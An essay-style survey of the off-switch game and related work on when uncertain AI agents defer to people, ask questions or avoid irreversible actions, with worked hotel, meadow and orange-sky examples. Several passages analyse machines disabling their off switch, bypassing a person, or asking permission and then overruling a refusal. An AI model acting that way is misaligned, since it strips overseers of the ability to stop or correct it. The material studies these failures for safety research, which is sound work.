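A flat bonus for asking works badly in the restaurant example. If the bonus is larger than the 1 point that asking takes off the score, the assistant will ask even when it is 99 per cent sure, and will keep asking after the person has replied. If the bonus is smaller than 1, the assistant will never ask. The bonus also gives the assistant no reason to use the answer. If it is certain that the later Friday scores 7 and the coming one 3, it will ask, collect the bonus, and book the later Friday whatever the person says.

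Designers could instead make the bonus equal to the expected improvement in the booking. But to calculate that, the agent would need probabilities for what the person wants and a model of how their answers depend on it, which would make it a reward-uncertain agent. A bonus for reducing uncertainty, which is close to what REIGN uses, also requires those probabilities, and it rewards even questions whose answers make no difference to the task.

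Training on dialogues is a more serious alternative, because a model that imitates good assistants closely enough will ask the same questions and act on the answers, whether or not it calculates any probabilities. The fine-tuned model in the CondAmbigQA tests did worse than one that never asked, but poor training may explain that result.

The stronger reply is that REVOIR adapted without retraining when users became able to correct answers, because its calculation already included the chance that the user would correct it. It asked fewer questions, while the fine-tuned model asked more, 4.1 per conversation instead of 3.3. Further training on dialogues with corrections might well fix this, but the designers would have to anticipate the change and collect the dialogues.

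## Why an uncertain agent lets itself be stopped

An off switch gives people another way to show a machine what they want. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Russell and his co-authors, works out when a machine has a reason not to disable the switch.

A machine with almost any goal may have a reason to keep people from switching it off, even if it has no survival instinct. A machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee might disable its off switch because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

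### Three moves and an incentive

In the game, a machine is considering a single action, which is worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person, for example by disabling the switch. It can propose the action and wait, and the person then either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Or it can switch itself off. Both players receive the same payoff:

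| Machine's move | Person would switch it off | Person would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that the person approves an action worth U. Waiting is worth E[π(U)U] on average, because the machine obtains U only if the person approves. If it doesn't wait, the best it can do is the larger of E[U] and 0. Its incentive to wait is the difference:

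Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

If Δ is positive, the machine does best by leaving the switch alone and letting the person decide, which is what deference means here.

The paper's first theorem assumes a rational person, who approves the action if U is positive and refuses if it is negative. Let G be the average gain from the action, counting every bad case as zero, and let L be the average loss, counting every good case as zero. Acting at once is worth G − L. Waiting is worth G, because the person blocks every loss. Waiting therefore beats acting by L and switching off by G, so Δ, its advantage over the better of those two options, is the smaller of G and L. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

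In *Human Compatible*, Russell gives the example of an assistant that could book an expensive hotel for its user, whom Neth calls Alice. The assistant thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. This is the same range as in the earlier example of a robot that waits for a person's decision, so booking is again worth 10 on average and waiting is worth 18. In the theorem's terms, G is 0.6 × 30 = 18 and L is 0.4 × 20 = 8.

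The result holds even if the assistant is fairly sure that Alice wants the hotel. If the range is −10 to 90, there is a 90 per cent chance that she wants it, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5. Booking is then worth 40 and waiting 40.5, so the assistant should still wait, though it gains only 0.5.

A corollary covers a machine that is certain of U. If U is positive, Δ = −U(1 − π), because the machine expects to lose U whenever the person refuses. If U is negative, Δ = Uπ, because it expects a loss whenever the person approves. Δ can't be above zero in either case, so the machine is indifferent at best, and only when it is sure that the person will make the choice it considers correct.

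A machine can have reasons other than uncertainty to accept shutdown. For example, designers could reward a fixed-objective machine for switching off on request. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lists several proposals that don't rely on uncertainty, including machines that cannot learn that anyone might shut them down and machines that prefer to be off. The corollary covers only machines with the payoffs in the table, which include no reward for obedience itself.

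### How many mistakes deference can survive

Neth drops the assumption that Alice's answer is always right. The assistant might mishear her, or she might be lying, perhaps for strategic reasons, or deceiving herself about what she wants. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, whether or not the booking is good for her, she will block some good bookings and let some bad ones through. Waiting is then worth G(1 − ε) − Lε.

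In the first version of the example, waiting is worth 18 − 26ε and booking at once is worth 10, so the assistant should wait if ε is below 8/26, or about 31 per cent. In the second version, waiting is worth 40.5 − 41ε, and the assistant should wait only if ε is below about 1.2 per cent. The table compares each assistant with a matched one that is certain of the mean value.

| Assistant's belief about the booking's value | Book at once | Propose and wait | Error rate above which it won't wait |
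|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 − 26ε | 31% |
| Certainly 10 | 10 | 10 − 10ε | 0% |
| Anything from −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 − 41ε | 1.2% |
| Certainly 40 | 40 | 40 − 40ε | 0% |

The uncertain assistant has an advantage over its matched rival, which will bypass Alice if there is any chance that she will answer wrongly. But the size of that advantage varies a great deal. When booking looks good on average, the uncertain assistant defers only if Alice's error rate is below L/(G + L), the possible losses as a share of possible gains and losses combined. If it sees little chance of loss, this threshold is close to zero. As Neth points out, for any error rate above zero, some assistant will be confident enough not to defer.

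The advantage matters most when the designers have misjudged their customers. Suppose they give the assistant the range from −40 to 60, but bookings are really worth from −60 to 40. Both assistants correctly believe that one answer in ten is wrong. The fixed one books for everybody, at an average value of −10, while the uncertain one waits, and its customers get 5.4 on average. But if the designers had chosen the range from −10 to 90, the uncertain assistant would also have booked without waiting, and its customers would have got −10 on average.

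An error in the assistant's model of the human can reverse the result. Suppose the range from −40 to 60 is correct, but the assistant expects one in ten of Alice's answers to be wrong, when in fact half are. It will wait, and Alice will get 5 on average instead of the 10 that the fixed assistant would have given her.

### Wrong refusals and wrong approvals

Wängberg and colleagues had already derived a more general formula, which allows any belief about U and any pattern of human mistakes. They treat an error-prone person as a rational one who sometimes has the opposite utility function, which lets them use ordinary game theory. They show that the machine's best move depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the person decides correctly in each case.

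If the person would approve the action, it goes ahead whether the machine acts at once or waits, so only refusals matter to that choice. The machine should therefore wait if the harm prevented by correct refusals is greater than the benefit lost through wrong ones.

This gives a machine more reason to bypass an overcautious supervisor than a careless one when an action looks good on average. In the second hotel example, suppose that Alice never refuses a good booking but carelessly approves half of the bad ones. Waiting is worth 40.25, so the assistant still defers. Now suppose that she catches every bad booking but refuses 2 per cent of the good ones. Waiting is then worth only 39.69, so the assistant books without her.

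*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* criticizes this analysis for treating an irrational person as someone who tries to minimize their own utility. That is an odd way to describe a person, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic, because someone who chooses wrongly between two options must pick the worse one. The paper's other objection, that the machine in this model never learns anything about what the person wants, seems more serious.

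### When people make fewer mistakes about important things

In Neth's version, Alice is as likely to be wrong about a disastrous booking as about a slightly disappointing one. Russell and his co-authors assume instead that people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. The probability of approval is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how error-prone the person is. As β approaches zero, the person becomes perfectly rational, and when β is very large they are practically tossing a coin.

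The paper's second theorem assumes that the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to wait is then

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

In the second term, C is a correction, meaning that the person overrides the choice the machine would have made by itself. The product |μ|Pr(C) is the average loss that corrections would cause if they happened independently of U.

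The first term is the benefit of the person's knowledge. π′ is the slope of the approval curve, or how much more likely the person is to approve if the action is slightly better. Its average, E[π′], is high if approval closely tracks the action's value. This average is multiplied by σ², so the person's knowledge is more useful to a machine that is less sure. If σ is zero, the first term is zero, and the machine has no positive incentive to wait.

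The proof uses the identity E[Uπ(U)] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′], which holds when U is normally distributed. Subtracting max{μ, 0} gives Δ. If μ is positive, Δ is −μ(1 − E[π]) plus the σ² term, where 1 − E[π] is the probability that the person stops an action the machine would have taken. If μ is negative, max{μ, 0} is zero, so Δ is μE[π] plus the σ² term, where E[π] is the probability that the person approves an action the machine would have dropped. In both cases Δ is −|μ|Pr(C) plus the σ² term, where Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the machine's choice.

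The formula also holds for other approval curves. The table below gives Δ for an action with an average value of 10 and two different people. One judges the value perfectly. The other makes a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 40, and approves whenever the value seems positive.

| Machine's uncertainty (σ) | Δ with the perfect judge | Δ with the poor judge |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.6 | 2.8 |
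| 5 | 0.04 | −3.8 |
| 0 | 0 | −4.0 |

The machine with σ = 30, which is about as uncertain as the assistant in the first hotel example, defers even to the poor judge. The machine with σ = 5 defers only to the perfect judge.

An uncertain agent should sometimes refuse to defer. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler would struggle to tell whether anything was wrong with its driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. This complicates the claim about safety, because the calculation that rightly leads a machine to ignore a toddler could also lead it to ignore a competent adult whom it has misjudged.

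### Hearing a refusal and obeying it

By Good's theorem, if hearing from Alice has no drawback in itself, the assistant can't expect to do worse by listening to her before it chooses. Neth argues that an assistant that defers to her also gives up the option of booking anyway after she refuses, so it doesn't follow from the theorem that it should always defer.

In the second hotel example, suppose that 2 per cent of Alice's answers are wrong. Deferring is then worth 40.5 − 0.82 = 39.68, slightly less than the 40 from booking at once. Listening first and then choosing freely is also worth 40, because the assistant would book even if she refused. A refusal would make it about 84 per cent sure that she didn't want the hotel, but booking would still have an expected value of about 2.8, because it would be worth 45 on average if she liked the hotel and −5 on average if she disliked it.

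This assistant is uncertain about its objective and satisfies every assumption of Good's theorem, yet it would ask Alice what she wanted and then overrule her. In the original game, listening to a person and obeying her lead to the same behavior, because a rational person's refusal always proves that the action is bad.

Neth considers the reply that a machine should sometimes ignore unreliable people. He agrees that this looks acceptable when the machine's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive partly because designers wouldn't have to specify the objective correctly, since the machine would let people stop it anyway. If obedience depends on the prior, a strange enough prior could produce a machine that asks for permission and disregards the answer. Neth doubts that designers could solve this by building a machine that assigns no probability to misleading answers, because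 a machine that naive about people would do badly at many useful tasks.

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) call a machine obedient if it shuts down properly whenever someone asks it to, whatever the machine believes. They treat the wisdom of the request separately, as a matter of the person's vigilance. A vigilant person asks for shutdown whenever letting the machine continue would be worse on average than stopping it, but may also ask when it isn't necessary.

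Carey and Everitt prove that a machine is beneficial on average if it is obedient, ensures that the person is vigilant, and can be shut down without leaving people worse off than a neutral baseline. The last condition rules out a machine that avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the machine obeys only because it expects the person's decision to be good enough. Carey and Everitt note that such a machine may ignore a less rational person or, as Carey had shown earlier, anyone if the machine's prior is wrong.

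*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the machine's task, so that no gain on the task could justify evading it. An assistant built this way would obey Alice's refusal even when it expected 2.8 from booking. But it would obey because of the priority rule, which a machine that was certain about everything else could also follow.

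Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more hopeful about machines that obey for a reason. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog would rather eat it, but drops it when he asks. Similarly, a machine may generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when a person asks. He argues that a shutdown request is credible evidence that continuing could be catastrophic, especially if people can express how worried they are. A machine that cares about people should then raise its estimate of that danger, and many such machines would want to stop.

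The hotel numbers give this some support. Suppose Alice can also say "absolutely not", and she says it by mistake for only one good booking in a thousand. If she says it for at least a tenth of the bad ones, the assistant does best to obey it, although it would overrule her ordinary "no". More expressive off switches could therefore help, but only if the machine correctly understood how people used them. Thorstad grants that a defender of the shutdown problem could assume machines that are badly confused about human preferences or indifferent to them.

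### A machine that learns from choices first

In the original game, the machine's belief about U is given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a first stage in which the machine has to learn it. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends the other a message. Here, the message is a set of choices between pairs of options. In one example, a person compares risottos made with different amounts of butter, and the machine uses the comparisons to estimate how much they would like any other amount. The machine can then replace their usual recipe with a new one, do nothing, or let the person decide.

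The people in this model have bounded rationality, meaning that they choose sensibly within their limits. When two options are nearly as good as each other, they may pick the worse one, but they rarely do so when the difference is large. Benavoli and colleagues prove four results about the machine's best move:

| | Person always chooses correctly | Person sometimes makes mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine is certain of the person's utility** | Deferring is as good as any other move | Deferring is never best |
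| **Machine is uncertain** | Deferring is always best | Deferring is best if the uncertainty is large enough compared with the person's errors |

These results agree with the original theorems. Uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for deferring to an imperfect person. If sending messages reduces utility, a machine that is certain of its objective won't defer even to a perfectly rational person, because it would gain nothing from an answer it thinks it already knows. The tie in the top-left cell therefore gives designers little reassurance, since it holds only when messages don't reduce utility.

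They also tested machines that learned from data. In each of 1,000 simulations, they generated a random utility function and gave the machine 30 noisy choices based on it. One machine kept only its best estimate of the utility function, as a standard neural network would. Three others approximated the full range of possible utility functions in different ways. The machine with the single estimate never deferred, while the other three sometimes did and made broadly similar decisions.

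Two of the four machines differed mainly in whether they accounted for uncertainty. One acted on a single best estimate and never deferred. The other, the simplest of the uncertain machines, had the same data and used the Laplace approximation, which centred its distribution on the same estimate and added a measure of how far off that estimate might be. Its deference therefore came from the added uncertainty. The comparison covers only how often the machines deferred, and a high rate isn't necessarily good for people. All the machines also had a correct model of how people made mistakes, so the experiment didn't test what happens when designers get that model wrong.

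People have no general reason to mislead a machine like this, because it is trying to do what they want. Benavoli and colleagues find an exception. A person who knew they were about to make a mistake at the off switch might do better by sending a false message beforehand.

A more practical problem is that companies training language models often show people two answers and require them to pick one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* shows that this can make a sensible person look irrational. Someone who considers two answers impossible to compare may pick one today and the other next week. A machine that assumes every pair has a better answer will treat the reversal as a mistake, and it may then have less reason to defer to that person.

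### When the machine knows things that the person doesn't

A perfectly rational person can still lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber, Subramani and colleagues including Russell, studies a version in which the machine and the person each know something the other doesn't.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only they know which. The machine has some code for the job, which works on only one of the two versions, and only the machine knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

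| Person's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits, the person has to decide without knowing which code the machine has. Someone with version 1.0 should refuse, because the code is worth −1 to them on average, and someone with version 2.0 should approve, because it is worth 2. The average result is 1.

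The two can do better if the machine runs the code for version 1.0 at once and waits only when it has the code for version 2.0. The person can still refuse the risky combination, worth −5, so it never happens. The average rises to 7/4. This is the best they can do without talking to each other, and it requires the machine to bypass a perfectly rational person half the time.

Garber and colleagues show that a machine can defer less to a person who is better informed. In a variant with three system versions, the machine always waits if the person knows only the first digit of their version number. If the person knows the whole number, the best plan is for the machine to run one type of code without asking. The person is better off under this plan, because the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Giving the machine less information can also make it defer less.

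The results are simpler when one side knows everything relevant that the other knows. If that side is the person, the machine can always defer without loss, but if it is the machine, it never needs to defer. This is worrying because very capable machines may well know far more than their supervisors about what an action will do, and being unsure what people want doesn't remove the problem.

Better explanations from the machine can let it defer more often. Suppose the machine in the file example can tell the person which code it has. The person then approves exactly when the code matches their system, the average payoff rises to 2, and the machine can wait every time. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine that can communicate everything it has observed can always defer. Partial communication is less reliable, and in some of their examples, letting the machine send one more message makes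 it defer less.

### What deference costs

If greater uncertainty makes a machine easier to stop, designers could be tempted to make it as uncertain as possible. Russell and his co-authors examine this by modeling a designer who knows roughly how much customers value an action and expects the machine to receive a noisy signal from each customer. The designer can make the machine more uncertain by having it treat the signal as less reliable than it is.

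This strengthens the machine's incentive to wait, but beyond a certain point it also makes the machine less useful. The loss is greater when the machine has more actions to choose from. The machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports. An off switch lets people block a bad proposal, but it doesn't help the machine find a good one, and a machine that largely ignores what customers tell it will often propose the wrong thing.

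In the hotel example, suppose that market research puts the value of a booking between −10 and 90, and that customers answer wrongly 5 per cent of the time when asked to approve one. An assistant that believes this research books without asking, and its customers get 40 on average. If the designers instead make it believe that the value is between −40 and 60, it waits for approval. Its customers then get 38.45 on average, about 4 per cent less, but they can stop it.

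If the research was badly wrong and bookings are really worth between −60 and 40, the first assistant's customers average −10 and the second's average 6.7. The wider belief therefore gives better results on average if there is more than about an 8.5 per cent chance that the research was that wrong. Designers who think the chance is that high don't need to exaggerate the assistant's uncertainty, because if they include that chance in its prior, it will wait for approval anyway.

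## Why an uncertain agent avoids irreversible actions

An off switch can prevent further harm, but it can't undo an irreversible action. Alice can cancel a hotel booking, but nobody can bring back an extinct species, and stopping a machine after it has felled half an ancient forest doesn't restore the trees. An agent that expects to learn more about what people want has a reason to hold back from irreversible actions. Economists studying land use worked out this reason in the 1970s.

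### The value of not deciding yet

Option value is the expected gain from keeping a choice open until more information arrives. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) introduced a version of it that economists call quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher considered an irreversible decision to develop a natural area. They assumed that information about the consequences would arrive with time whether or not the development went ahead, as Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value*. Arrow and Fisher showed that the prospect of this information strengthens the case for postponing development.

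The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines the term as the increase in expected benefits from waiting. A planner deciding what to do with a piece of land calculates it by taking the expected value of waiting and subtracting the value of the better commitment available today, either developing the land or preserving it for ever. Unlike an older kind of option value, quasi-option value doesn't depend on people disliking risk, so it also applies to an agent that simply maximizes expected reward.

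### Clearing a meadow

Suppose a machine can clear a wild meadow to grow crops. Clearing is equally likely to be worth +12 or −10 to the local people, depending on what they want, so it is worth +1 on average. Leaving the meadow alone is worth 0. The machine can also wait a season before deciding, which reduces the payoff by 2.

If the machine will learn what people want during the season, it can clear the meadow when that is worth +12 and leave it alone otherwise. Waiting is then worth 6 − 2 = 4, more than the average of 1 from clearing now, so the machine waits. If it will learn nothing, clearing will still be worth 1 on average after the season. Waiting is then worth 1 − 2 = −1, so the machine clears the meadow at once.

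Now suppose people's wishes will become clear whether the machine acts or waits, and the machine could easily restore the meadow, so that an unwanted clearing means a loss of only 1 in total. Clearing at once is then worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5, which is more than waiting is worth.

| Situation | Clear at once | Wait | Uncertain machine | Machine certain of +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting reveals what people want | 1 | 4 | Waits | Clears |
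| Waiting reveals nothing | 1 | −1 | Clears | Clears |
| The machine can undo the clearing | 5.5 | 4 | Clears | Clears |

The machine in the last column is the matched fixed-objective agent. It is certain that clearing is worth +1, so it expects only to lose 2 by waiting, and it clears in all three cases. In the third case both machines clear the meadow, but only the uncertain one will restore it if people turn out to want it back.

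Uncertainty about the objective therefore protects the meadow only if the machine expects evidence and waiting is cheap enough. (A machine with a large enough penalty on big effects would leave the meadow alone even if it expected to learn nothing.)

The rule for when to ask a question also determines when the machine should wait. Let p be the probability that people want the clearing, L the loss from clearing if they don't, and c the loss from waiting for a reliable answer. When clearing looks good on average, the machine should wait if c is less than (1 − p)L, which is 5 for the meadow. A richer harvest doesn't change this threshold, because a machine that waits can still get the harvest if people want the clearing. If the delay loses part of the harvest, c includes that part.

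If the machine can repair some of the damage, L is the loss that remains after the repair. If waiting reduces the payoff by 2, the machine waits when that remaining loss is above 4. The argument therefore also applies to actions that are only partly irreversible.

A machine with a fixed objective might wait for a soil test, but only a machine that is uncertain about its objective will wait for evidence about what people want.

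That difference can matter a lot if the designers have the odds wrong. Suppose both machines are designed on the assumption that half of all communities want their meadow cleared, but only one in five does. The fixed machine clears every meadow, for an average value of −5.6, while the uncertain one waits and averages 0.4. If 95 per cent of communities want the clearing, the fixed machine does better, averaging 10.9 against 9.4.

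### When more learning doesn't favour flexibility

Arrow and Fisher's planner learns by letting time pass, but an agent can sometimes learn only by acting. Suppose people can't tell whether they want the meadow cleared until they see part of it cleared. The machine could clear a tenth and watch how they react. If they like the result, it clears the rest and they get the full 12. If they don't, they lose 1. This trial is worth 5.5 on average, so an uncertain machine would deliberately do something irreversible on a small scale.

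Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, asked more generally whether expecting better information makes people keep more options open. He compared decision-makers who have the same beliefs today but expect to learn different amounts before their next decision.

When an irreversible choice is all-or-nothing, an agent that should wait when it expects to learn a little should also wait when it expects to learn more. Committing now is worth the same however much information is coming, because an agent that has committed can't use it, while the value of staying flexible can only rise as the information improves. Epstein proves a similar result for a planner who can pave any fraction of a stretch of farmland. The more the planner expects to learn, the less farmland it should pave now.

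In his model of savings, by contrast, a person divides their wealth between three periods, and spending is irreversible. After the first period, they will learn something about the return on their savings. Better information gives them a reason to save more at first, so that they can take advantage of what they learn. But it also improves their prospects, which gives them a reason to spend more today. Which effect is larger depends on their relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. Better information makes them save more if this number is below 1, and less if it is above 1.

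The effect can also reverse for a firm that must buy equipment before it learns the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. If workers are a poor substitute for equipment, better information may lead the firm to buy more equipment, even though it can't undo the purchase.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the firm isn't a real exception, because the question is whether better information moves people towards the most flexible choice, which isn't always the smallest purchase. They accept that exceptions exist but consider them special and probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies one kind, which arises when people are reluctant to shift consumption between periods. Epstein's savers with risk aversion above 1 are an example.

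An AI that clears land or releases a new organism faces something close to the all-or-nothing choice, where expecting to learn more can only be a reason to wait. An assistant that manages a family's money is more like the saver, and might reasonably spend more now because it expects better information later.

Epstein also shows that there is no general relationship between how behaviour changes when an agent is more uncertain today and how it changes when the agent expects to learn more tomorrow. Designers therefore can't rely on extra uncertainty to make a machine wait. As with the durian buyer, that uncertainty doesn't change the machine's behaviour if the average stays the same and the machine expects no evidence.

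Even when option value favours waiting, it may not be the largest consideration. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests were worth to the rest of the world.

### The orange sky

Russell gives the example of a machine that finds a remedy for climate change that would also turn the sky orange. If the machine's fixed objective covers the climate but leaves out the colour of the sky, it will use the remedy. In *If We Succeed*, Russell expects an uncertain machine to be "minimally invasive", meaning it will generally avoid changing things whose value to people it doesn't know.

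An uncertain machine will leave the sky alone only if it has a way to find out what people want or some reason to think they prefer the sky as it is. Suppose the climate benefit is worth 30, and the machine has no idea how people would feel about an orange sky, so it treats +100 and −100 as equally likely. The two possibilities cancel out, and the remedy is worth 30 on average. If the machine could learn nothing more, it would turn the sky orange, just like the machine that never considered the colour.

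If the machine can ask, it will use the remedy if it is worth 130 and drop it if it is worth −70. Asking is therefore worth 65 minus the loss from the delay, and the machine should ask if that loss is below 35. The loss from waiting for an opinion poll would presumably be far smaller, so the prediction that the machine will ask looks right in this case.

However, people may not know how they would feel about an orange sky until they have lived under one, and finding out could take years. In climate policy, waiting can also do permanent damage. The OECD notes that money spent on controlling the climate may be unrecoverable, but warming that happens during the delay may also be irreversible. If waiting would reduce the payoff by 50, the uncertain machine would act at once, despite an even chance that people would hate the result.

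An uncertain agent might also look for ways to keep options open, such as a method of turning the sky blue again if a plan would change its color. Russell says that even a machine that knows nothing about human preferences will take "empowering" actions, which widen the range of things people can do. These actions have option value, since people can then use whichever option they turn out to want.

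### Learning when mistakes are final

In the meadow example, the machine knew the possible losses. A machine in an unfamiliar environment may not know which actions are dangerous, and most learning algorithms with formal guarantees find out by trying everything. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. An agent with no other information can't tell which is which, and it gets only one attempt.

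An uncertain agent needs help from someone who knows more. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained agents to detect and avoid states that they couldn't get out of by themselves, and to ask for help if they entered one anyway. In a range of control tasks, these agents learned from less experience and needed fewer interventions than agents trained by existing methods. Their example of an irreversible state is a robot arm that has pushed an object off a table. A person can pick the object up again, so help can come after that mistake, but it has to come before a mistake that nobody can repair.

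*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies that harder case. In each of T rounds, an agent faces a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises an AI doctor. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these probabilities for the actions taken is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent never sees the probabilities. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

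The mentor's advice can be reused only if it carries over to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues describe each situation by a list of n numbers and assume that reusing advice from another situation adds to the risk by at most L times the distance between the two, where L is a constant. Under this assumption, which they call local generalization, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, for example, should be nearly right for a 3.1 mm spot.

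Asking a mentor for help isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks in a shrinking share of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows. In the worst case, the agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would.

The proof relies on many small risks adding up. Suppose the possible situations form a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and a coin toss settles which of two actions is right in each section. Let L be 1. The wrong action then adds about a 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe on average. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 questions can learn the right action in at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes, which leaves it about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

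The positive result requires the mentor's behaviour to be more regular than a series of coin tosses. The agent must know a set of possible policies that includes the mentor's, and the set must be simple enough that an ordinary algorithm could learn the mentor's policy if mistakes weren't catastrophic. Under these assumptions, regret over T rounds falls towards zero roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)). The number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), which is slower than T, so the agent asks in a shrinking share of rounds.

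The agent predicts what the mentor would do, then looks for a similar situation in which the mentor told it to take that action. If even the most similar one is too different, the agent asks the mentor what to do, which keeps each mistake small. It also asks at random from time to time to improve its predictions, and this learning keeps the number of mistakes low.

The 2025 paper extends this approach to agents that also have to earn reward, in environments where actions can have permanent effects and nobody resets the agent. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. This is a stricter test than in some earlier work, which judged agents only on how well they did from wherever they had ended up. Under that earlier test, an agent stuck in a permanently bad state counted as successful because none of its later actions made any difference.

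Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average shortfall per round and its rate of asking both approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. The total shortfall and the number of questions each grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table below shows what this implies, ignoring constants and slower-growing factors.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation (n) | Share of rounds with a question, after a million rounds | Rounds needed to reduce that share to 1% |
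|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

Even 10 numbers would be a very crude description of a patient or a busy road. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee becomes very weak when n is large, because the agent has to ask about situations throughout an n-dimensional space. They suggest that starting the agent with existing data could help a great deal, and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

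The agent in these papers also has no probability distribution over what people want, so it isn't uncertain about its reward in the usual sense. It asks only what the mentor would do, and if the mentor is reckless, the guarantee allows the agent to be nearly as reckless. The results are good evidence that asking for help can make learning safe when mistakes can't be undone, but they support the case for uncertainty about objectives only indirectly.

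### An agent that is confidently wrong

Option value depends on the agent's own beliefs, so an overconfident agent loses its advantage here, as it did with the restaurant booking. With the original numbers in the meadow example, the agent waits only if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that people don't want the meadow cleared.

The problem is worse if the truth isn't among the possibilities the agent considers. Plaut and colleagues point out that Bayesian approaches to asking for help need a prior that includes the true model of the world, or something close to it. If none of a machine's candidate objectives depends on the colour of the sky, it won't expect to gain anything by asking about the colour or by avoiding irreversible changes to it.

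An agent must also trust itself to use the evidence well, as Good's theorem assumes. Neth doubts that real agents will, because exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so they can only approximate it.

One reply is that, as with asking questions, the machine needs very little doubt to hold back when the stakes are high. If the harm from an unwanted clearing were 10,000 instead of 10, a 0.02 per cent chance that the clearing was unwanted would be enough to stop it. Designers could therefore make sure that the machine never completely rules out serious harm. But it would still have to recognize which actions might cause that harm, because it would get little done if it suspected all of them.

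The asking-for-help algorithms are a better reply, because their distance check doesn't depend on how confident the agent is. If the mentor has never told the agent to take a certain action, the agent has no earlier case to compare, so it asks. Such an agent would ask before releasing a new chemical into the atmosphere, even if it had never considered that people might care about the colour of the sky.

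This protection depends on how well the agent judges which situations are similar. The guarantees assume that it measures distances between situations perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Building one remains a major open problem. For example, suppose the risk of cancer rose sharply for spots larger than 3 mm. An agent that judged similarity by size alone would treat a 3.1 mm spot as familiar, and it could repeat the advice for a 3 mm spot without asking anyone.

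## Human behaviour as evidence of what people want

An agent that asks for help learns only when somebody answers. People also show what they want when nobody has asked them, for example by grabbing a robot's arm as it reaches for the wrong cup. The machine's human model gives the probability of each thing a person might do under each candidate objective, and Bayes' rule does the rest:

P(θ | c) ∝ P(c | θ) × P(θ)

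Here θ is again what the person wants, and c is what they did. The machine raises the probability of objectives that made the behaviour likely and lowers the probability of the others. If every objective made the behaviour equally likely, the machine learns nothing about θ from it.

### People who usually choose well

The standard human model is the one from *The Off-Switch Game*, in which people slip mostly when little is at stake. That game offered only two options, approving and refusing. For any set of options, the probability that a person picks option c is

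P(c | θ) = exp(R(c, θ)/β) / Σ_c′ exp(R(c′, θ)/β)

where R(c, θ) is what the option is worth to them and β again measures how error-prone they are. Researchers call such a person noisily rational or Boltzmann-rational, after the physicist whose formula for the energies of particles has the same shape.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula from a modest assumption. They suppose that a person's choices fall short of the best option by a certain amount on average, and then pick the probabilities that assume as little as possible beyond that. (They multiply by β instead of dividing by it, so in their paper a high β means a more rational person.)

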